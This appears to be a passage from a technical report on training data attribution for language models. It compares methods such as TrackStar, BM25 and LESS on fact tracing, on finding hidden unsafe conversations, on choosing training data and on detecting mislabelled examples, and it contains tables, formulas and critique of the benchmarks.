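TrackStar is a second-order method that turns each text into a vector of length one and takes the dot product of two such vectors:

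$$s(z,q)=\frac{G(z)^\top G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert},\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

The calculation starts from the loss gradient, summed over all of a passage's tokens or, for a query, over only the answer's tokens. It leaves out the embedding layer. Akyürek and colleagues had their best results on FTRACE with that layer, possibly because it picks up shared words.

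Some parameters have large gradients on almost any text and would dominate the dot product. TrackStar therefore divides each parameter's gradient by $\sqrt V$, where $V$ is a running estimate of that parameter's average squared gradient. Adafactor, the optimiser used to train the models, already keeps this estimate to scale its steps.

A gradient with 8 billion entries is too large to store for every passage, so a random projection $P$ compresses it. Chang and colleagues group the network's weights into 16 blocks and multiply each block's gradient matrix on both sides by random matrices. This reduces each block to a 64 by 64 matrix, for a total of 65,536 numbers per passage. The projection approximately preserves dot products between gradients. The compressed gradients for C4 still take up 87 terabytes, but they only have to be computed once and can be reused for any query.

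The matrix $R$ stands in for the Hessian. Since $R^{-1/2}$ multiplies both vectors, the dot product contains the full correction $R^{-1}$. The usual choice is a matrix $R_{\text{train}}$ built from the training gradients, but with it the top results included many texts that merely resembled the query template. TrackStar mixes in a second matrix built from the gradients of the queries:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}$$

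All the queries involve completing a fact, so their gradients share large components. The mixed matrix shrinks those components, leaving more weight on what is specific to each fact. Chang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.99 for C4 so that the matrix shrinks roughly the 1,000 strongest of the 65,536 components.

Finally, TrackStar scales both vectors to length one, which turns the dot product into a cosine.

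### Results on the Wikipedia sentences

The table gives the rankings' scores. Its first row gives the effect of training on the labelled supporting sentences. The rows from "Gradient dot product" down show what each of TrackStar's steps adds.

| Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled supporting sentences | – | – | +0.52% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% |
| Gecko embeddings | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% |
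| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 | +0.35% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | 0.358 | +0.65% |
| Cosine with ordinary Hessian | 0.290 | 0.399 | +0.85% |
| Cosine with optimiser correction | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71% |
| Cosine with both | 0.295 | 0.406 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar (both, mixed Hessian) | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |

BM25 is far better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but one training step on a sentence from TrackStar's top ten raises the probability of the right answer more than twice as much as a step on one from BM25's. Even sentences labelled as stating the fact raise it by only 0.52%. Park and colleagues found something similar when they deleted texts from FTRACE, whereas this experiment trained a much larger model further on individual texts.

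TrackStar still has the highest tail-patch score when only the top-ranked sentence is counted (+1.90%, against +0.81% for BM25), and also under two other sets of templates. The order of BM25 and Gecko does change, with Gecko scoring higher on the top sentence and BM25 on the top ten.

Scaling the gradients to unit length makes the largest difference. The plain dot product scores lower than BM25 on both the tail-patch score and MRR, so using gradients is not enough to reverse the ranking.

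### Results on all of C4

For C4, Chang and colleagues ran fewer variants. Both of the simpler gradient methods in this table include the optimiser correction.

| Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| Gecko embeddings | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 0.393 | +1.95% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 0.015 | +0.04% |

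The reversal is slightly larger here, where every candidate is a text that the model trained on. TrackStar has about half of BM25's MRR, but it finds at least one supporting passage in the top ten for 51.5% of the facts, which is respectable with 365 million passages to choose from. The plain dot product mostly retrieves long, irrelevant passages, because a gradient summed over 2,000 tokens tends to be large.

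### TRAK and the size of the candidate set

TRAK's score of 0.001 is surprising because its MRR on FTRACE was 0.42. When Chang and colleagues recreated the earlier setting, with about 300 wrong candidates per fact, TRAK reached 0.401, so most of the drop seems to come from ranking all 19.6 million sentences. If one sentence in 100,000 has an inflated score for every query, a pool of 300 will probably contain no such sentences, but the full set will contain about 200, enough to fill the top ten.

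The gradient methods also change order. Park and colleagues found TRAK well ahead of TracIn on the small pools, but on the full set TRAK falls behind the plain gradient dot product, which is TracIn with a single checkpoint. The models differ as well, so the number of candidates may not be the only reason.

According to Chang and colleagues, TRAK fails because it doesn't scale gradients to length one and because it uses log-odds gradients with one correction for the whole text. Multiplying each token's gradient by its own factor $1-p$, which turns it back into the gradient of the ordinary loss, raised the MRR from 0.001 to 0.122. Yu and colleagues found the opposite on FTRACE, where removing that factor made TRAK much better at picking texts to delete. The kind of text may explain the difference. After fine-tuning on short factual sentences, a word that the model predicts with confidence may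 be the fact it has just memorised. In ordinary prose, it is more often a word like "of", and log-odds gradients give hundreds of such words as much weight as the name that matters.

### What the influential passages contain

Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten C4 passages by how they relate to the query. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the results support the fact, and another 40% or so contain at least part of one entity's name. Across all queries, 62% of the results contain at least part of the answer.

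Some of the non-supporting passages seem to strengthen a general expectation about the answer. For the query about what Disneyland is named after, the top passage explains that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. This trains the model to follow "is named after" with the name of a person whose surname resembles the place's name. For the query about which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra is from, the top passage is a listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.

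Partial name matches are more common for rare facts. For example, the model correctly gives Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top passage is a biography of another man named Alemayehu, a political scientist who writes about Ethiopia. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model's answer may be a guess based on the association between a name and a nationality.

Other passages support the answer only if the reader makes an inference. For the query about the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, TrackStar's first result states that he was born in Amsterdam. A reader could infer "Dutch" from this, but the passage is not labeled as support.

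A smaller number of passages are noise. The top passage for the query about the city where Cadillac was formed advertises a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. Long, repetitive pages often cause problems because many weakly relevant sentences can add up to a high score. One such page repeats that an entry "is only available in" a list of languages ending in English, and it ranks third for a query that the model wrongly answers with "English".

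Evidence that doesn't rely on TrackStar also supports the role of general expectations. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, cites research in which language models recalled facts even though no training text mentioned both entities. The researchers explained this by expectations about likely answers and transfer from related facts.

### Larger models and longer training

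TrackStar's MRR rises with model size and over the course of pretraining. Chang and colleagues infer that more capable models rely more on texts that state a fact, so that influence and factual support align more closely. They don't expect the two to match completely, because even for the largest model the labelled sentences have much less effect than the texts TrackStar retrieves.

The trend is real, but it may have another explanation. A larger model may have more distinct gradients for, say, two people called Alemayehu, which would make supporting texts easier for TrackStar to find even if the model depended on them no more than before. A more direct test would compare the tail-patch scores of the labelled sentences with those of the sentences TrackStar retrieves, as the models grow. A large model also doesn't guarantee that a gradient method will find the supporting texts. *Under the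 Influence* cites a finding that EK-FAC, applied to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, ranked supporting documents among its top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. The method and texts differ from those of Chang and colleagues, so this finding doesn't contradict their trend.

### Whether the tail-patch score measures influence

Chang and colleagues conclude that factual support and causal influence are misaligned. The strength of that conclusion depends on what a tail-patch step measures. To a first approximation, it measures the similarity between the training example's gradient and the query's gradient, with the optimiser correction applied only to the former. TrackStar applies the correction to both and adds other steps, but it starts from the same two gradients at the same finished model. BM25 uses no gradients. The tail-patch metric therefore favours gradient methods by construction,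 much as labels that depend on shared names favour BM25.

This can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the plain dot product should do best, but the passages it retrieves from C4 have almost no effect on the answer. Chang and colleagues also find this surprising, because scaling gradients to length one and mixing in the queries' gradients both lower the rank of texts that affect the loss in general, and some of those texts should also have a large effect on the answer. They conclude that the corrections remove noise. Random projection is one likely source of noise, because its error grows with the length of the gradients. Among 365 million passages, those with the largest gradients can reach the top of the list through error alone.

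The small effect of the labelled sentences is harder to dismiss, because no attribution method chose them and Chang and colleagues measured the effect by training on them. The shared gradients may make TrackStar look better than it is, but they can't explain why sentences that state a fact raise the fact's probability so little.

A better explanation for part of that result is saturation, since the model already knows most of the facts by the time it takes the extra step. Chang and colleagues report the scores on the Wikipedia sentences separately for facts that the model gets right and wrong:

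| Sentences used for the extra step | Facts the model gets right | Facts the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled supporting sentences | +0.32% | +1.10% |
| BM25's top ten | +0.30% | +0.66% |
| TrackStar's top ten | +0.69% | +1.42% |

They stress that the methods rank in much the same order in both columns. The gaps between the methods change, however. The labelled sentences have less than half the effect of TrackStar's for facts the model gets right, but more than three quarters for facts it gets wrong. The sample contains far more facts the model gets right, so the overall gap looks larger than it would for new facts. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how common the facts are, so prior knowledge may not account for all of the change.

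It is also unclear whether the effect is specific to the fact being queried. A text that makes the model more likely to answer "English" to every question about languages gets a good tail-patch score for each query whose answer is English. The text does affect the model, but few people would accept it as the origin of one particular fact. When Yu and colleagues repeated the removal test on FTRACE, they also checked other facts with the same relation. A similar check after each tail-patch step would show how much of TrackStar's lead comes from general effects like this.

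The experiment shows that the texts that state a fact are often not the ones that would most strengthen the finished model's answer if it trained on them now. It does not show which texts originally led the model to that answer. This report later examines how well the tail-patch score agrees with retraining on smaller models.

Chang and colleagues give two reasons not to attribute the whole gap in MRR to the model: their fact-tracing task favours methods that match words, and TrackStar itself could be improved. A later experiment by Yu and colleagues supports the second reason. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about invented functions, each of which always returns the same made-up symbol, so only these documents could have taught the model the right answers. BM25 ranked all of them first. A version of TrackStar without the optimiser correction or the mixed Hessian recovered 14%. It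 recovered 96% when Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds gradients and scored each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens. The first version had missed most of the documents that taught the model the facts, so TrackStar's low MRR on C4 may also be partly due to similar approximation error.

The improvement disappeared in a harder test, in which Yu and colleagues added one-line texts that copied the wording of the queries but gave the same symbol as the output of a different function. The improved TrackStar recovered only 13% of the right documents, while BM25 recovered 96% and the plain gradient dot product, with the same two changes, recovered 99%. Yu and colleagues suspect, but have not verified, that scaling to length one, the step that helped TrackStar most on C4, hurt it here by favouring the very short texts.

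### Later comparisons

BM25's lead on factual support has held up in later work. On the FTRACE facts, Jiao and colleagues measured an MRR of 0.80 for BM25 and 0.32 for the best gradient method, using Llama-3.2-1B. Tail-patch scores are harder to compare across papers because later papers have changed how the score is computed. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes it as a measure of "direct, causal impact", but trains GPT-2 on the top 128 examples together in one step and records the change in log-probability. A set of repetitive examples can do well on that version even if a more varied set would teach the model more about other queries. The results are also on a different scale from the percentages for C4.

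With yet another version, BM25 comes out ahead of TrackStar. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, propose a method called DABGO that works backwards from the query. It takes a text that the model has generated and makes two altered copies of the model, one trained for ten steps to make the text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. For small steps of size $c$ this is approximately

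$$s(z,q)\approx 2c\,\left|\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(q;\theta)\right|$$

where $F$ is a diagonal matrix of average squared gradients. DABGO is thus close to a second-order method, but it never has to compute or store a gradient for each training example when it scores them. The cost is two passes over the whole training set for every query.

Berdoz and colleagues trained small models in the style of GPT-2, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and another on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. They took one step on the top $k$ examples together and measured the absolute change in the probability of the generated text, as a percentage of its original value. These are the results for $k=10$:

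| Method | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| BM25 | 57.0 | 103.0 |
| TrackStar | 8.9 | 56.2 |
| Gecko embeddings | 29.9 | 215.8 |
| DABGO | 77.7 | 355.1 |

On Wikipedia, BM25 has more than six times TrackStar's score, and for $k=1$ it also beats DABGO. The queries probably help BM25 because they are whole sentences written by a small model, which may reuse phrases from its training data. For the prompt "Ancient Rome.", the model wrote a sentence containing "centered on the city of Rome", a phrase that also appears in one of the training texts. Word matching is a good way to find the source of a repeated phrase, but a one-word answer like "USA" gives it far fewer words to match.

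The score also uses the absolute value of the change in probability, so examples that make the text less likely count as much as examples that make it more likely, whereas Chang and colleagues subtract the effects of the former. Random examples change the probability by half on Gutenberg, so part of every score in that column comes from the extra training step itself.

Neither difference explains why TrackStar does no better than random choice on Wikipedia. Berdoz and colleagues left out the mixed Hessian, but in the ablations of Chang and colleagues, leaving it out lowered the tail-patch score only from 0.90% to 0.87%. TrackStar's top result for the sentence about Rome was a list of rulers in the British Isles, which suggests that the method failed outright in this setting. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the earlier result on C4, though it shows that TrackStar's advantage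 may not carry over to a small model and whole-sentence queries.

Berdoz and colleagues also removed the top 20, 50 and 100 examples for four Gutenberg texts and retrained the model each time. The loss on the generated texts rose most when they removed DABGO's choices. They did not run this check on the Wikipedia model, where BM25 had come closest to DABGO.

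## DATE-LM: one set of methods on three tasks

The experiments on FTRACE and C4 use only short factual statements as queries. People also want to use attribution scores to remove harmful training data and to choose what to train on next, and a method that traces facts well may not do either of these well. Jiao and colleagues built DATE-LM in 2025 to run largely the same methods on all three tasks. In each task, a method scores a fixed pool of training examples against a fixed set of queries. The researchers then either compare the ranking with labels or train a model on the highest-scoring examples.

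DATE-LM uses practical tasks partly because it considers the LDS infeasible for large language models. It also argues that such retraining tests don't fully measure how useful a method is in applications.

The comparison includes BM25, representation similarity, the gradient dot product, gradient cosine, EK-FAC and two methods not yet described in this report, LESS and DataInf. LESS corrects the gradients for the optimiser, compresses them to 8,192 numbers and takes the cosine, so it resembles TrackStar without the Hessian. DataInf is a second-order method that reduces the computation needed for the inverse Hessian by averaging many easily computed inverses instead of inverting the average matrix. EK-FAC and DataInf needed too much computation for the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, so their results cover only Pythia-1b and Llama-3.2-1B.

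### Tracing planted wrong answers

Jiao and colleagues suspected that BM25 leads on FTRACE because the queries share so many words with the supporting texts. For their own test, they used short factual prompts with brief answers. They picked 20 answers, such as "Italy", and set aside a tenth of the prompts with each answer as possible queries. They put the rest in the training set but changed the answers to half of them, always replacing a given answer with the same wrong one. "Italy" became "Canada", so one training example completes "Caciocavallo was created in the country of" with "Canada". The training set has 5,473 examples, including 3,000 unrelated facts.

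After fine-tuning a model on this set, DATE-LM kept the held-out prompts to which the model gave the planted wrong answer in all five attempts. For example, the model completed "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada". According to *Counterfact*, the description published with the dataset, the training examples a method should find are mainly those with altered answers. There are about 60 of them on average for each of the 20 entities.

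The wrong answers clearly come from the altered examples. Llama-3.1-8B gives the planted answer to 43.6% of the held-out prompts after training on the altered examples, and to 1.9% without them. FTRACE has no comparable evidence linking a model's answers to particular training examples.

The table compares the results for Llama-3.2-1B with those on a small version of FTRACE. The last column comes from a removal test, in which Jiao and colleagues deleted the ten examples that each method scored highest for each entity, fine-tuned again and counted the queries that still got the planted answer. Lower figures are better in that column.

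| Method | FTRACE: MRR | FTRACE: Recall@50 | Altered facts: MRR | Altered facts: Recall@50 | Planted answers left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.797 | 0.858 | 0.683 | 0.236 | 22.2% |
| Representation similarity | 0.547 | 0.450 | 0.758 | 0.552 | 28.3% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.032 | 0.049 | 0.786 | 0.465 | 24.1% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.265 | 0.129 | 0.839 | 0.584 | 10.2% |
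| LESS | 0.317 | 0.165 | 0.807 | 0.573 | 14.8% |
| DataInf | 0.032 | 0.049 | 0.785 | 0.475 | 19.4% |
| EK-FAC | 0.083 | 0.087 | 0.881 | 0.485 | 14.8% |

BM25 goes from first place on FTRACE to last on the altered facts, mainly because the gradient methods do much better on the altered facts. BM25's own MRR doesn't change much. It falls from 0.797 to 0.683 here and from 0.850 to 0.826 for Llama-3.1-8B, and it rises from 0.680 to 0.771 for Pythia-1b.

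Part of that improvement may come from the number of correct examples. Each FTRACE query has 10 in a pool of 6,708, while a query about an altered fact has about 60 in a smaller pool, so a correct example is more likely to land near the top. BM25 benefits from this too, which may hide some of the harm that the new design does to it. Its Recall@50 falls much further than its MRR. (Recall@50 is evidently the share of all correct examples here, so it can't reach 1 when there are 60 of them.)

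The two label-based metrics also favour different methods on the altered facts:

| Model | Highest MRR | Highest Recall@50 | Fewest planted answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | Gradient cosine (0.836) | LESS (0.500) | LESS (12.4%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | EK-FAC (0.881) | Gradient cosine (0.584) | Gradient cosine (10.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LESS (0.991) | Gradient cosine (0.626) | Gradient cosine (1.0%) |

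EK-FAC usually ranks one correct example very high but finds fewer of the others than gradient cosine does. The project's website, *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards*, ranks methods by the average of the two metrics, which puts gradient cosine ahead of EK-FAC for Llama-3.2-1B.

Some of these leads amount to only a few queries because the query sets are small: 66 queries for Pythia-1b, 36 for Llama-3.2-1B and 115 for Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-3.2-1B, EK-FAC's lead in MRR over gradient cosine is equivalent to moving the first correct example from second place to first in three queries. BM25's deficit to gradient cosine is equivalent to the same change in about eleven queries. Each model also has its own set of queries, which is why even BM25's scores vary between models.

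In all three models, the method with the highest Recall@50 also does best on the removal test, and the method with the highest MRR never does. This makes sense, because deleting ten examples should have more effect if many of them are correct than if only the first one is. But methods with similar Recall@50 can still differ on the removal test. For Llama-3.1-8B, representation similarity and gradient cosine score almost the same on both label-based metrics (an MRR of 0.965 against 0.970, and a Recall@50 of 0.625 against 0.626), yet after removal, 20.2% of the planted answers are left for representation similarity and only 1.0% for gradient cosine. All altered examples get the same label, but some apparently affect the retrained models more than others.

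Like the first removal test on FTRACE, this one lacks a comparison with models retrained on the full data. A new random seed alone could change the results a lot, because the training set pairs the same kind of prompt with "Italy" and "Canada" about equally often. Llama-3.1-8B gives the right answer to 37.2% of the held-out prompts and the planted one to 43.6%. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the size of any one drop.

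### Whether altered answers remove a bias

Jiao and colleagues argue that FTRACE unfairly favors methods that match words, and they support this with a removal test on FTRACE. For Llama-3.1-8B, LESS has an MRR of 0.010 and BM25 has 0.850. But when they delete the ten examples LESS ranks highest and retrain the model, it gets 29.3% of the facts right, compared with 39.3% for BM25. The labels and the removal test therefore rank the two methods in opposite orders, much as they did when Park and colleagues compared BM25 with TRAK. On the altered facts, gradient methods lead on both the labels and the removal test, and Jiao and colleagues conclude that their design gives a more meaningful test. It also fits the original aim of Akyürek and colleagues, who wanted to find the examples that taught a model a fact.

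The strongest objection is that the altered examples don't support the fact in the query. A sentence about where a cheese was created neither states nor implies that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. In FTRACE, a query and its supporting texts are about the same fact, so they usually share both its subject and its answer. The altered examples lack the query's subject because Jiao and colleagues held out the whole prompt, and this reduces their word overlap with the query far more than the wrong answer does. If the training set contained a false sentence about Ferrero's death in Canada, BM25 would find it as easily as a true one about Italy.

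The query and the altered examples still share one word, "Canada", which is the query's completion and the examples' label. A method could therefore do fairly well by finding training examples with the same answer. Searching for the answer word alone would show how much of the gradient methods' lead comes from this.

Replacing the entities therefore changes what the test measures. FTRACE's labels mark texts that state a particular fact, while the new labels mark texts that taught the model to answer a type of prompt wrongly. The new labels are better evidence of causes because the model had no other likely source for the wrong answers. But they don't show that BM25's lead in finding factual support was a bias, since the pool need not contain a text that states the queried fact.

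The source of the texts, the number of correct examples and the form of the queries also changed. Yu and colleagues point out that comparing benchmarks that differ in so many ways can't show why their results conflict. Their own experiments with invented facts suggest that the wording matters more than whether the model could have known the answer. In one, they taught Qwen3.5-4B arbitrary rules for sending objects to queues, such as one that depends on whether a vehicle has stalled, and then asked about new objects in new phrasing. The model could have learned the rules only from the fine-tuning data, but the words for the deciding attribute still linked the queries to the training texts. BM25 did well, while no gradient-based method in its standard form recovered more than 32% of the right documents.

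A benchmark can make word overlap a less reliable cue and still test for factual support. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) includes 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles, paraphrases that count as correct, texts on the same topic that leave out the answer, and reworded questions. A method that relies on shared words can confuse an article with a similar text that lacks the answer, but the correct texts still contain the fact that the query is about.

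### Finding unsafe conversations

For the second task, Jiao and colleagues hid between 66 and 97 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones. They did this separately with unsafe conversations from ToxicChat, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench. The queries are 10 to 30 other unsafe conversations from the same collection, and a training example's final score is its average score over the queries.

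A harder version adds between 66 and 121 safe look-alikes, in which a user makes a similarly harmful request and the assistant refuses. Developers include such refusals to make models safer, so a filter that removes them does harm. The table gives the AUPRC without and then with the look-alikes, averaged over the three collections.

| Method | Pythia-1b | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
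| Representation similarity | 0.672 → 0.498 | 0.759 → 0.597 | 0.989 → 0.585 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.584 → 0.466 | 0.686 → 0.510 | 0.567 → 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.704 → 0.515 | 0.695 → 0.481 | 0.627 → 0.372 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.522 → 0.326 | 0.550 → 0.302 | 0.371 → 0.234 |
| DataInf | 0.563 → 0.328 | 0.552 → 0.304 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 → 0.313 | 0.609 → 0.334 | – |

With Llama-3.1-8B, representation similarity is nearly perfect until the look-alikes are added. Jiao and colleagues inspected the 100 examples that each method scored highest using Llama-3.2-1B, and found many refusals among them. The methods had partly been recognising the style of the requests. Adding the look-alikes only lowers the score of Wildguard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe conversations, from 0.827 to 0.817. Wildguard then beats every attribution method, even though it doesn't use the model under study.

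The two versions differ in more than the extra candidates. For Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest-response, the AUPRC of LESS rose from 0.615 without the look-alikes to 0.744 with them. Adding wrong candidates can't improve a fixed ranking, so the scores of the other examples must have changed, presumably because the model had also trained on the refusals.

On these averages, the three methods that use a cosine (representation similarity, gradient cosine and LESS) beat the dot product and both second-order methods for every model, with and without look-alikes. Chang and colleagues also saw a large benefit from scaling gradients to length one. Most of the exceptions in individual collections are on ToxicChat. Without look-alikes, EK-FAC scores 0.216 there with Pythia-1b, against 0.106 for gradient cosine, and the dot product scores 0.470 with Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.280 for gradient cosine. With look-alikes,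 LESS loses narrowly to the dot product with Llama-3.1-8B and to EK-FAC with Llama-3.2-1B. On JailbreakBench without look-alikes, all the gradient-based methods score at least 0.999 with the two smaller models, so representation similarity comes last among the attribution methods, with 0.986 and 0.854. On the altered facts, EK-FAC has the highest MRR for Llama-3.2-1B.

The choice of query matters far more than the choice between a cosine and a dot product. In the main results, each query pairs an unsafe prompt with a reference response from the dataset. Jiao and colleagues also tried the unsafe responses that Pythia-1b itself had written. With these, the AUPRC of all five gradient-based methods on JailbreakBench fell from at least 0.999 to at most 0.007, about what a random ranking would get. They attribute the failure to noisy gradients and use the reference responses, which also keep the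 queries the same for every model. But someone investigating a harmful response usually starts from what the model wrote. The high scores show that the methods can find conversations similar to known unsafe ones, which a good classifier can do as well. Li and colleagues, who defined the counterfactual specification, found a similar sensitivity in tests with planted backdoors. In one setting, the AUPRC of LESS rose from 0.108 to 0.414 when they changed the measured behaviour.

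AUPRC also doesn't predict which filter makes the model safest. In another test without look-alikes, Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples each method scored highest, retrained the model and had GPT-4o rate its responses. They compared LESS with representation similarity, Wildguard and a gradient-based detector called GradSafe. LESS left the smallest share of responses with the worst rating in all nine combinations of model and collection. This included the combinations with Llama-3.1-8B, where representation similarity had a much higher AUPRC. LESS may find the unsafe examples that affect the model most, while AUPRC weights all unsafe examples equally.

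The nine wins are unlikely to be pure luck, but the individual results are noisy. On JailbreakBench, removing the 30 examples that representation similarity ranked highest raised the share of worst-rated responses from Llama-3.1-8B from 60.0% to 74.0%. The method's AUPRC was 0.980, so nearly all 30 must have been unsafe, and it is hard to see why removing them would make the model less safe. Jiao and colleagues average over five rounds of sampling responses, which doesn't reduce the randomness from training.

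### Choosing data for further training

The third task is to choose useful training data. Jiao and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on web text and saved copies after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. Each method scored a million new passages against queries from LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The researchers then trained the model for 200 more steps on 100,000 of the passages and averaged its accuracy over seven other tests.

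| How the passages were chosen | Accuracy from step 10,000 (%) | Accuracy from step 30,000 (%) | Computation relative to random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Gradient cosine | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| Classifier for educational text | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

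Every method beats random choice, but by about one percentage point at most. From step 30,000, BM25 and gradient cosine both beat it by 0.43 points. Repeating a run with a different seed changes the average by up to 0.1 points, so BM25, representation similarity and gradient cosine are effectively tied in both columns. Computing the gradients took about 10 hours on eight GPUs, while the training took 1.5 hours. The best result from step 30,000 comes from a classifier that rates passages by their educational value and uses neither the queries nor the model.

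More accurate attribution scores would probably not make these small gains much larger. MATES uses a small language model to predict how one training step on a passage would change the loss on the queries. Jiao and colleagues also measured this change directly, much as a tail-patch test does, and chose passages by the measured values. This took much more computation but reached 50.36% from step 30,000, only 0.10 points above BM25.

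A more likely explanation is that the methods score passages one at a time against one set of queries, while the outcome depends on how 100,000 passages together affect results on seven other tests. A thousand passages that each help with the same thing may add little as a group. To make the selected passages more varied, Jiao and colleagues add random noise to every method's scores. They tried four noise levels and report the best one for each method, an advantage that random choice doesn't have. At the wrong noise level, some attribution methods do worse than random choice.

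The order of the methods also depends on which tests go into the average. The leaderboard averages nine tests instead of seven, which moves representation similarity from fourth place to first in the results from step 10,000.

Even perfect knowledge of which examples shaped the model so far might not help with this task, because the model has already trained on them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes this point while arguing that researchers should judge attribution methods by their use in pretraining decisions. The paper supports attribution on the grounds that it can explain why some data helps.

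The results on selecting fine-tuning data support the gradient methods even less. Jiao and colleagues chose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B for one of three tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) or BBH (mostly reasoning puzzles). Three random selections averaged 60.2%, 59.6% and 65.6% on these tests, respectively. Gradient cosine scored 58.4%, 57.8% and 65.5%, and LESS scored 60.0%, 59.5% and 64.2%, all below the random averages. LESS was designed for this task, although Jiao and colleagues computed its gradients from one checkpoint rather than the three its developers used. The best method on MMLU and BBH was a variant of representation similarity that takes a weighted average of the model's internal states over the whole text. It scored 62.4% and 66.9%, using about half as much computation as LESS. On GSM8K it matched the random average,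 and BM25 came first with 60.2%.

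## Finding mislabelled, corrupted and poisoned training examples

DATE-LM's search for hidden unsafe conversations belongs to an older family of tests that use deliberately damaged training data. Such tests are popular because the experimenters know which examples they damaged and can compare many methods without retraining. Finding bad examples is also useful in itself. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, cite estimates that 8% to 20% of labels in real datasets are wrong.

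In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) proposed judging attribution methods by how well they detect poisoned examples, because they concluded that leave-one-out effects are too unstable to judge methods by. They measured these effects on two small image tasks, then again with a different random initialisation. The average correlation between the two sets of measurements was only 0.04 on one task and 0.01 on the other.

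### Self-influence and harm to trusted data

Researchers score a suspect example in one of two ways. One is self-influence, the example's score as its own query:

$$s_{\text{self}}(z)=\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$$

A high self-influence score means that giving an example extra weight would greatly reduce its own loss. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that this is typical of mislabelled examples, because the model has to fit the wrong label while other data supports the correct one. When they ranked the original MNIST images of handwritten digits by self-influence, which doesn't require any clean data, they judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous, including a "3" that looks more like an 8.

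The other is an example's harm to a small trusted set $T$ with verified labels, measured by summing the example's scores over the set, $\sum_{t\in T}s(z,t)$. Examples with the most negative totals are inspected first. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) describes a variant that uses only test images the model gets wrong. On MNIST and a collection of chest X-rays, training images with flipped labels tended to increase the loss on these test images, while most other training images reduced it.

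A small calculation shows why both approaches can work. In the last layer of a classifier, the loss gradient is the product of an error vector $e$ and the model's internal vector $h$. The error vector is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. The gradient similarity of a training example and a trusted example is therefore

$$s_{\text{grad}}(z,t)=\big(e(z)^\top e(t)\big)\,\big(h(z)^\top h(t)\big)$$

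Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. Its error vector is $(0.9,-0.9)$. A trusted photograph of a cat, to which the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, has the error vector $(-0.2,0.2)$. The dot product of the two is −0.36, so if the photographs have similar internal vectors, training on the mislabelled one worsens the model's prediction for the trusted one. With the right label, the first photograph would have the error vector $(-0.1,0.1)$, and the dot product would be +0.04. Without a Hessian, self-influence grows with the squared length of the error vector, which is 1.62 with the wrong label and 0.02 with the right one. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) describes the same pattern more generally, with mislabelled examples tending to have large gradients that point the opposite way from those of normal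 examples.

The signal fades when the model memorises the wrong label. Once it gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 for the mislabelled cat, the product with the trusted cat shrinks from −0.36 to −0.004. TracIn can still use checkpoints saved before the model memorised the label, unlike methods that use only the final model.

### Label noise in CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues, who introduced the counterfactual specification, tested harm to a trusted set using three surrogates for the model's behaviour on that set. They gave wrong labels to 20% of 45,000 photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on all 45,000. Another 5,000 photographs with correct labels formed the trusted set. They compared gradient similarity, TracIn and the second-order method LiSSA.

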